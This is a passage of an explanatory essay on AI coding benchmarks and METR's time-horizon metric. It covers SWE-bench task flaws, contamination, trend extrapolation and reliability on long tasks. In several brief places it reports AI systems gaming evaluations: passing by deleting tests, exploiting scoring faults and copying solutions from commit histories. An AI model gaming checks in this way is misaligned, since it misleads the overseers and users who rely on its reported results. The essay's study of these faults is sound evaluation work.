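SWE-Llama wrote its change in one go and couldn't run any code, but today's agents can. In a typical task that Anthropic described in late 2024, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a script that reproduced the fault, used it to check its change, and submitted the change after 12 steps. The change passed the hidden tests. Other tasks took more than 100 steps. Because an agent can't see the hidden tests, it often submits a change as finished that then fails them.

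### From 2% to 93.9%

To build the benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests, then ran the tests to confirm that the fix changed the results. This left 2,294 tasks. The best model in October 2023 solved 1.96% of them.

In August 2024 OpenAI released a checked set of 500 of these tasks, called SWE-bench Verified, and most later scores use it. The table's figures for August 2025 and February 2026 come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and Clark cites the last one.

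| When | Score | System | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1.96% | Claude 2, without tools | Original 2,294 |
| August 2024 | 20% | Best agent on the public leaderboard | Original 2,294 |
| August 2024 | 33.2% | GPT-4o with a scaffold called Agentless | Verified 500 |
| Late 2024 | 49% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools | Verified 500 |
| About August 2025 | 74.9% | Best result at the time | Verified 500 |
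| February 2026 | 80.9% | Best result at the time | Verified 500 |
| Spring 2026 | 93.9% | Claude Mythos Preview | Verified 500 |

Part of the early rise in scores came from fairer tasks and better tools rather than better models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks with its best scaffold and 33.2% of the Verified ones. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

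The later rise in scores is harder to explain away. The failure rate on Verified fell from 51% to about 6% between late 2024 and spring 2026.

OpenAI made the new set because many of the original tasks were unfair. It worked with the SWE-bench team and recruited 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task on whether the description was clear and whether the tests would accept any valid solution. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of them. It then selected as many of the remaining tasks as possible that would take a developer more than an hour, and filled the other places at random.

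In one unfair task, a user of the scikit-learn library noticed that the code ignored a setting called `copy` and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test requires the software to show a warning about that setting, with the exact wording that the developers chose in a discussion the agent never sees.

This screening made the scores more meaningful, but it also selected tasks that are clearer than much of what engineers do. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the developers expected 39% of the tasks to take under 15 minutes, 52% to take between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three of the 500 to take more than four hours. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django.

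Brand and Denain wrote in June 2025 that if scores became too high to separate systems, known as saturation, this would be strong evidence that AI can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects by itself. On their reading, the 2026 scores support the claim that AI completes delegated tasks, at least of this kind. The scores are much weaker evidence about AI's ability to build large features or new products. Even for small fixes, passing the tests doesn't mean that a project's maintainers would accept the change.

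### Faults that make a score too low

By early 2026 the best score on Verified was rising slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. The engineers found that 59.4% of the tasks (about 82) had material faults in their tests or descriptions.

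In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one task is to make pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, show type information in its diagrams. The hidden tests try to load a function named `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the task description. A correct solution that uses any other name fails before the tests check what its code does.

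In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three faults. The benchmark task based on it describes only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fix the described fault and still fail.

OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks it audited, or 59.4%, but it chose those tasks for their difficulty, so the rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362. Brand and Denain had earlier put the error rate at 5% to 10%, after checking 40 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved. The estimates differ partly because reviewers have to judge how much a capable engineer could reasonably infer from a vague description.

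If all 82 tasks were impossible, no system could score above 83.6%. But Claude Mythos Preview failed only about 30 of the 500, so it must have passed at least about 50 of the tasks OpenAI's reviewers considered faulty. Some of these may be more solvable than the reviewers thought, since a model can sometimes use a project's conventions to guess which name its developers would choose. Claude Mythos Preview may also have seen the answers.

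### Faults that make a score too high

Every project in SWE-bench is public, along with its past fixes and release notes, so contamination is hard to avoid. To look for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each Verified task, changing its approach over 15 turns. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash output the corrected code for one Django task, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identifier.

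Contamination can also help a model pass an unfair test. The tests for another Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. An engineer who had never seen the real fix would probably have failed.

These examples prove that the models had seen some of the answers, but they don't show how many points this added to their scores. Jimenez and colleagues compared scores on tasks from before and after 2023 and found little difference for most models. This is weak evidence that later models' scores aren't inflated, because the 2023 models failed nearly every task and had been trained on older data.

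An AI system can also pass by fitting its answer to the tests. Schesch and Ernst (2026), in *Merge-Bench*, write that repairs by GenProg, an older program-repair system, usually passed by deleting functions or tests, or by handling only the inputs that the tests used. Hiding the tests makes this harder, but a hidden test can still check too little. For example, SWE-bench Verified runs only the tests in the files that the developers changed along with their fix. Brand and Denain cite research in which some passing solutions broke other tests in the same project.

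Schesch and Ernst's benchmark doesn't use tests, so models can't exploit them. It contains 7,938 places where two programmers had edited the same lines and someone had to combine the edits. It compares a model's version with that person's version, ignoring comments and spacing, and therefore rejects correct code that differs in other ways. The best models match fewer than 60% of the answers, but they could be correct in more than 60% of cases.

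In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and draws on both public and private projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249.

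The faults in Pro both lower and raise scores. Many tests are too strict, but the engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.

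Adding or subtracting 30 points won't correct a Pro score, because some broken tasks reject good work, others accept bad work, and a model may pass an unfair task by guessing, remembering or copying. The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% is too large for a fixed set of faults alone to explain, but those faults could easily account for a lead of two or three points.

### The tools and the count of tasks

DeepSeek reported that its R1-0528 model solved 57.6% of SWE-bench Verified with the Agentless scaffold. Epoch AI ran the same model with its own tools and got 33%. Some models in Epoch's tests failed tasks because they could not use the tools correctly, even where they might have been able to fix the code.

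A score therefore measures a model and its tools together. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, points out that it can be hard to tell whether the model or the tools improved. This matters little to a company choosing an agent, since it will use both, but it matters more to a forecaster because models and tools may not keep improving at the same rate.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs SWE-Bench Pro in one framework, which makes scores easier to compare. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also documents the hardware, because a slow or badly configured machine can make a correct solution fail.

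Even the number of tasks can vary. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that developers have often left out tasks that would not run reliably on their computers. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, though Anthropic later fixed the problems and used all 500. A model that solves 358 of 477 tasks scores 75%. If the other 23 counted as failures, it would score 71.6%. That difference is more than half the progress the leading models made between August 2025 and February 2026.

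### What remains after saturation

A model that fails about 30 of 500 tasks can gain at most six more points, however much better it becomes at engineering. A flat line near the top of the scale therefore does not show that progress has stopped. Small differences between the leaders also mean little. If we treat the tasks as independent, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.939 × 0.061/500) ≈ 0.011,

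or about 1.1 percentage points. Two equally good models could easily score 93% and 95%. And if many of the remaining tasks are faulty, the model with the higher score might just remember more of the original fixes.

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, leaves more room for improvement by using much larger tasks. The agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can run the original with any input, read its documentation and try some of the tests, but on average 34% of the tests stay hidden. To solve the task, the agent's version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test.

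According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks. The scores on Epoch's current leaderboard aren't comparable with those in the original paper, because the leaderboard leaves out the small programs and gives each attempt up to seven days and 10 billion tokens.

MirrorCode removes some of SWE-bench's problems. The original program defines the exact output for any input, so the agent doesn't have to guess the wording of a warning. The agent's code runs separately from the original during scoring, so it can't call the program it is meant to replace. But somebody else has already decided what the software should do, as with rebuilding a game from its machine instructions.

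Results on other new tests are lower. Agents used an average of 27 million tokens per attempt on SWE-Marathon, a test made up of very long tasks. Bhati reports that no system in the initial study solved more than 30% of the tasks, and that the researchers saw agents exploiting the scoring in 13.8% of attempts. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) tested agents on code licensed from private businesses, with tasks such as correcting bills and moving customers to a new system. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 38.8%.

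It is too early to conclude from the gap between 38.8% on Real-SWE and 93.9% on SWE-bench that much of the SWE-bench score is memory. Real-SWE's private code reduces contamination, but its tasks are also harder, often involving several connected services. There are only ten tasks, so one task going from always failing to always passing would raise the score by ten points. Each system tried each task eight times, but repeated attempts don't make the tasks more varied.

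Combining several benchmarks makes a forecast less dependent on one flawed test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167, even though both fields offered tasks that a machine could check.

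Newer models have since replaced both, but a high rank on such an index still doesn't guarantee good work in an ordinary job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Four questions to ask about a new score

1. **What did the developers test?** Look for the model, its tools and the number of tasks, and for any chance that the answers were in the training data.
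2. **Who specified the task?** An agent that receives a clear bug report or an existing program to copy has less to work out than an engineer who receives a vague complaint.
3. **What counted as success?** Check whether tests or people judged the work, whether the agent could see the tests, and whether the score uses one attempt or the best of several.
4. **What did it cost?** Include computing, time and any human help. A low score can also mean that the agent ran out of budget, since many benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task.

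In one of the most impressive results in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. The original is open source, so the model may have seen it in training. Epoch found that agents also rebuilt programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on some that they did seem to have memorized, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of the results.

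The existing toolkit specified the task. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which counts as a failure under MirrorCode's rule but would be close enough for most users. The work took 14 hours and cost $251, while Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need between two and 17 weeks. An agent can therefore do weeks of programming for much less than an engineer's pay when an existing program defines every correct output. MirrorCode wasn't designed to measure how much it would cost to get the same program from a biologist's description of what she needs.

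## Measuring the length of task AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of human work, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing, so unlike a benchmark score, it isn't capped at 100%. Time horizons have risen exponentially since 2019, and many people cite METR's chart of them when they predict that AI will soon take over large pieces of software work.

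### How METR gets from a stopwatch to a horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to a statistical reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

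METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the times for the successful ones. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of the two times, so one hour and four hours give two hours. One very slow attempt raises the geometric mean less than it would raise an ordinary average.

The tasks take people from a second to about 30 hours. METR used 228 of them for most of 2026. Of these, 66 are small pieces of everyday software work, 157 are more varied problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and five are research-engineering problems that should take an expert about eight hours each. Each task has a precise goal and a program that scores the result.

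METR then runs the agent on every task, usually six to eight times, with a limit on time and tokens. An agent sometimes passes by exploiting a fault in the scoring, so reviewers check suspicious runs and re-score them where necessary.

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR describes this with a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. If *t* is the human time for a task, the agent's chance of success is

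*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*))).

A computer finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The number *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The same curve gives horizons for higher success rates, such as 80%.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.6, with natural logarithms. The formula gives it a 70% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 30% chance of completing an eight-hour task. The two tasks are equally far from the horizon on a logarithmic scale, because one is a quarter of its length and the other is four times its length.

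Some of the tasks closely resemble each other, so METR groups the tasks into about 80 families. It divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To estimate the uncertainty in the horizon, METR repeatedly draws random samples of the families, tasks and attempts, and fits the curve again each time. The resulting interval shows how much the horizon might have differed with another set of similar tasks.

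A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

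METR also counts a task as long only if it doesn't split easily into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks. Debugging a complicated system can be a long task, because each fix reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

The people METR times know little or nothing about the project beforehand, so METR thinks they probably take longer than a professional would on equivalent work in their usual job. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours.

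### How the trend became steeper

METR introduced the method in March 2025 in a paper by Kwa and colleagues, which used 170 tasks. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation in the leading models' horizons (*R*² = 0.98). *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) cites the METR paper's best-known prediction, that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

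METR released the next version, *Time Horizon 1.1*, in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring was easy to cheat. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

The table gives the horizons of five models in minutes, before and after the revision.

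| Model | Release | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Interval for revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The revision lowered the estimate for GPT-4, the oldest model in the table, and raised the estimates for the other four, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 197 days, partly because METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

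The same data give a doubling time of six and a half months, a little over four months or just under three months, depending on the starting year. A later starting year gives a more relevant estimate if companies have changed how they train models, but it also includes fewer models, so one unusual result has more influence.

There was evidence of an acceleration before the revision. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* reports that Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. METR's choice of tasks is therefore less likely to explain the whole acceleration.

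In March 2026, METR found a mistake in its calculation. An extra term in the fitting procedure had made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it reduced the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The rest of the title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the new tasks as far longer than the original ones. Citing The Information, it reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles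 roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates. METR also added a few tasks that require judgment and have no automatic check, and models did worse on those.

### Testing the trend on 2026

The doubling times from January 2026 make predictions that we can compare with later results. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon at the end of 2025, at 320 minutes. If the horizon doubles every *T* days, then after *D* days it will be

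320 × 2^(*D*/*T*) minutes.

The table applies this formula to February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and to November 2026.

| Doubling time | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 197 days (models since 2019) | 7 hours | 19 hours |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 8 hours | 37 hours |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 10 hours | 93 hours |
| **Measured** | **about 12 hours** | **about 40 hours** |

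The February result was above all three predictions, but Cotra gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes all of them. A few tasks also had a large effect on the result. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that difference comes from four research-engineering problems. The success rate on one of them rose from 0% with Opus 4.5 to 100% with Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably legitimate.

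The November result is more informative because more time had passed. If a working week is 40 hours, the result is close to the middle prediction and about twice the lowest. However, METR dates models by their release, and OpenAI was already using GPT-6 Astra in early September, when it published the Navier–Stokes proof. By then only about nine and a half months had passed since Opus 4.5's release, so the three doubling times give predictions of about 15, 25 and 51 hours.

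Going from 320 minutes to 40 hours takes 2.9 doublings. Over nine and a half to 12 months, that is one doubling every 3.3 to 4.1 months, which fits the reported 3.6 months. So the horizon seems to have kept growing at about its recent pace, considerably faster than the original seven-month trend.

The starting value is uncertain too. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was about 660 minutes, which is within its interval, then even with a 197-day doubling time the horizon would have reached 40 hours after a year. But if METR's March correction lowered the starting value by 20%, the predictions for November fall to 15, 30 and 74 hours, and the slow trend fits even worse.

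The change of tasks is a bigger problem for the comparison. In January, new tasks and updated human completion times raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, although the model was the same. If the November result is off by a similar factor, the horizon on comparable tasks could be from 26 to 62 hours.

The November result can also test several people's predictions. In January, Cotra gave a median prediction of 24 hours for the time horizon at the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. She started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised her estimate because progress might have accelerated. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' computing budgets. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of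 that slowdown yet.

Others had expected faster progress. Before August 2025, Greenblatt had found some arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling. Those arguments might have implied an eight-hour horizon by that month. GPT-5 reached 138 minutes on the original tasks, and Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much.

### Too few long tasks and too many estimated times

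Even after the January revision, METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours and few that the best models couldn't complete. When a model fails on only a handful of long tasks, the data provide little information about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task, so that part of the estimate is an extrapolation from the shape of the curve.

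METR has responded by adding long tasks. Doubling their number in January lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. The November update should have helped with this problem too, but most of its new tasks have estimated times, because paying several experts to spend a week or more on the same task is expensive.

The estimates can be far off. In a March 2026 research note, METR compared them with measured times on tasks that had both. It found that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, while 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of three. For an eight-hour task, a factor of four covers estimates from two to 32 hours.

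These errors probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task can be at the top of a list of lengths either because it is very long or because someone overestimated it. METR's rough correction would reduce the leading horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out zero or 60%. As a simpler check, it treated every task longer than eight hours as if it took exactly eight. Recent horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few badly overestimated tasks can't explain the long horizons by themselves.

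Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change. In the blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in human times to METR's calculation in several ways. None of these changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

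METR's average leaves out failed human attempts, even though an engineer giving up after ten hours is some evidence that a task is long. In another correction, ErnestScribbler included these attempts, which made the models look stronger by raising their time horizons by 28% to 47%.

Errors in METR's task times would change the doubling time if they grow or shrink with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger engineers may have worked on the harder tasks, though the public data can't test this. If so, a typical engineer would take longer on the long tasks than METR recorded, and the horizon has grown faster than the chart shows. Overestimating the longest tasks would instead make the growth look faster than it was.

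This matters a great deal for the November result. If the new week-long tasks really take half as long as METR estimated, and the times for the older, shorter tasks are right, the horizon would be 20 hours. It would have doubled 1.9 times since November 2025, or once every five to six months. A factor of two is well within the range of error that METR found in its estimates, so much of the difference between the fast trend and the original one could come from errors in guessing the length of tasks that nobody had timed. The estimates would have to be biased in the same direction, though, because random errors in individual tasks would have a smaller effect.

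METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis. It estimates that a different selection could often double or halve a model's horizon. The published intervals cover this uncertainty only for tasks of the same general kind, so they don't show how an agent would do on tasks with a vague goal or in a large code base full of undocumented decisions. METR has found that agents do worse on such messy tasks, and warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs.

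### Whether every doubling means the same thing

The logistic curve can also distort the result. Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person only a few seconds, and the curve becomes shallower to fit those failures, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. METR showed this by changing the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though it now passed more tasks.

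METR tried about a dozen other ways to relate success to task length. For recent models, reasonable alternatives reduced the 50% horizon by up to 35%, and most results stayed within the published intervals. The method that best predicted results on task families not used to fit it was a slight variant of METR's own that used the same value of *β* for every model.

Nguyen and Fithian improved on that version. They used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate the shape of the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range, but it hardly changed between about two minutes and 30 minutes, so a model that could do the two-minute tasks was close to being able to do the half-hour ones.

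It was therefore much easier for AI to go from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart. GPT-4 was near the bottom of the flat stretch in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above it two years later, so part of the growth in horizon between them came from only a small gain in ability. That can't explain the growth since then.

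Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but they are concerned about extending the method to longer tasks, because nothing guarantees that the steady relationship between task length and difficulty will continue. If 200-hour tasks are hardly more difficult than 40-hour tasks, a small improvement in a model could raise its horizon from one week of work to five. If difficulty rises sharply somewhere in that range, the horizon could stall while models continue to improve.

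### An exponential or the start of a plateau

Growth that eventually levels off can look exponential for a long time. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Their curve has its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

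Comparing those two figures is unfair because the fits minimise different errors, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, which gives the newest models nearly all the influence on their fit. Overestimating GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes by a factor of two adds about 29 to the sum of squared errors, while missing a horizon of 170 minutes by 20% adds more than 1,100. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so the same proportional error counts equally for an old model and a new one.

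Later measurements are a better test, and the plateau in Ge and colleagues' fit did not happen. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its maximum height at its inflection point. METR's original values on either side of the fitted inflection point, June 2025, were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, so the fitted curve must level off at about three and a half hours. Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on the revised tasks in the month that Ge and colleagues published.

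METR generally responds to proposals for an S-curve by saying that the horizon has shown no sign of slowing, and that when only the early part of such a curve is visible, small changes in the data can lead to wildly different estimates of its maximum height. The failed fit is a good example. But this also limits what supporters of the exponential can conclude, because data that can't locate a ceiling can't rule out one just above the latest result.

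Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible, and they did not present their curve as a rigorous forecast. They treat a model's ability as the product of two technologies, which might explain the growth. The first is the base model, which improves as developers make it larger and train it on more data. The second is reasoning, in which developers train a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Each follows its own S-curve, and reasoning began its rapid rise in late 2024, at about the time the base model's improvement was slowing. The product of such curves can look like one continuous exponential as long as a new curve begins before the last one levels off.

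In this version, the inflection point for reasoning comes in June 2026. The November update shows no sign of a slowdown after that date, although METR's measurements are too imprecise to detect a small one over a few months. The argument also doesn't depend on the date. If the exponential is a series of separate advances, it will continue only if researchers keep finding new ones. They have done so regularly for the past decade, which is a good reason to expect more advances but doesn't guarantee them.

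The trend also depends on money. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and more computing power for the rest. *METR Time Horizons* argues that companies can't keep increasing computing power at the recent rate much beyond 2030, because the cost would run into trillions of dollars. But it notes that the horizon grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, up from about threefold before, without a matching acceleration in computing power. That suggests better methods can make up for slower growth in spending, at least for a time.

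## Reliability on long tasks

An agent that succeeds half the time can save a lot of work if somebody checks the results. Suppose a task takes an engineer eight hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes her one hour. If she does the task herself whenever the attempt fails, she spends 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours on average instead of eight. She saves time as long as the agent succeeds more than one time in eight.

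If an agent succeeds 50% of the time and nobody checks its work, half of the finished work is wrong. Most real reviewers catch some failures but not all. A reviewer who catches nine failures in ten will accept 50 good changes and five bad ones from every 100 attempts, so about 9% of the accepted changes are faulty. If the agent succeeded 90% of the time, the same reviewer would accept only one bad change for every 90 good ones. Marcus objects that METR's chart has no data at 95% or 99% success, the rates that matter for the claim that AI can work without review.

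### How errors compound

If an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, and all *n* steps must be right, it completes the task with probability *r*ⁿ. At 99% per step, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. Over 1,000 steps, 99.9% per step gives only a 37% chance, and the agent would need 99.99% per step for a 90% chance.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that any one of them ruins the task, and that the agent never repairs them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same idea to METR's data, using minutes of human work instead of steps. He assumes that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon *h* as its half-life. On a task that takes a person time *t*,

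success rate = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 16-hour horizon completes 50% of 16-hour tasks but only 25% of 32-hour tasks, because it has to succeed in both halves of the longer task. If *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, its horizon for any other success rate *p* is *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5.

The table gives these horizons for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The last two columns show how long each horizon would take to reach 16 hours if horizons double every seven months (METR's original trend) or every 3.6 months (the recent rate).

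| Success rate | Horizon | Wait at 7 months per doubling | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | None | None |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 66 months | 34 months |

An agent that completed 99% of 16-hour tasks would have a 50% horizon of about 1,100 hours, more than half a year of full-time work. Each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires a horizon ten times as long, or 3.3 more doublings. That takes almost two years on the original trend and one year at the recent rate.

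### Comparing the model with measured horizons

Ord's curve has one adjustable number and METR's has two, but Ord found that they fitted METR's early data about equally well. Measured 80% horizons are a harder test of his curve. The figures for GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post that quotes METR's report on the model.

| Model | 50% horizon, as first reported | 80% horizon from Ord's formula | Measured 80% horizon |
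|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The formula's estimate is close for the first model but more than three times too high for the last. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon became about five times as long, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. METR's fitting mistake, which made the curves too shallow until March 2026, somewhat exaggerated this gap.

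One model with an odd mix of passes and failures doesn't establish a trend, though. Across all the models in METR's original paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar rate. But these horizons may start out much shorter on real work. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure.

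In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant failure rate. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve:

success rate = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*).

When *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. When *k* is below 1, the failure rate is high at first and falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

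With *k* at 0.6 and a 16-hour horizon, the agent does better on very long tasks, completing 20% of 64-hour tasks instead of 6%. But its 80% horizon falls from 5.2 hours to 2.4, and its 99% horizon falls from 14 minutes to 50 seconds. The 99% horizon also depends on the choice of curve. Hamilton's curve gives one that is one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve, which fits the data slightly better. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report them because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

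### Failures that repeat

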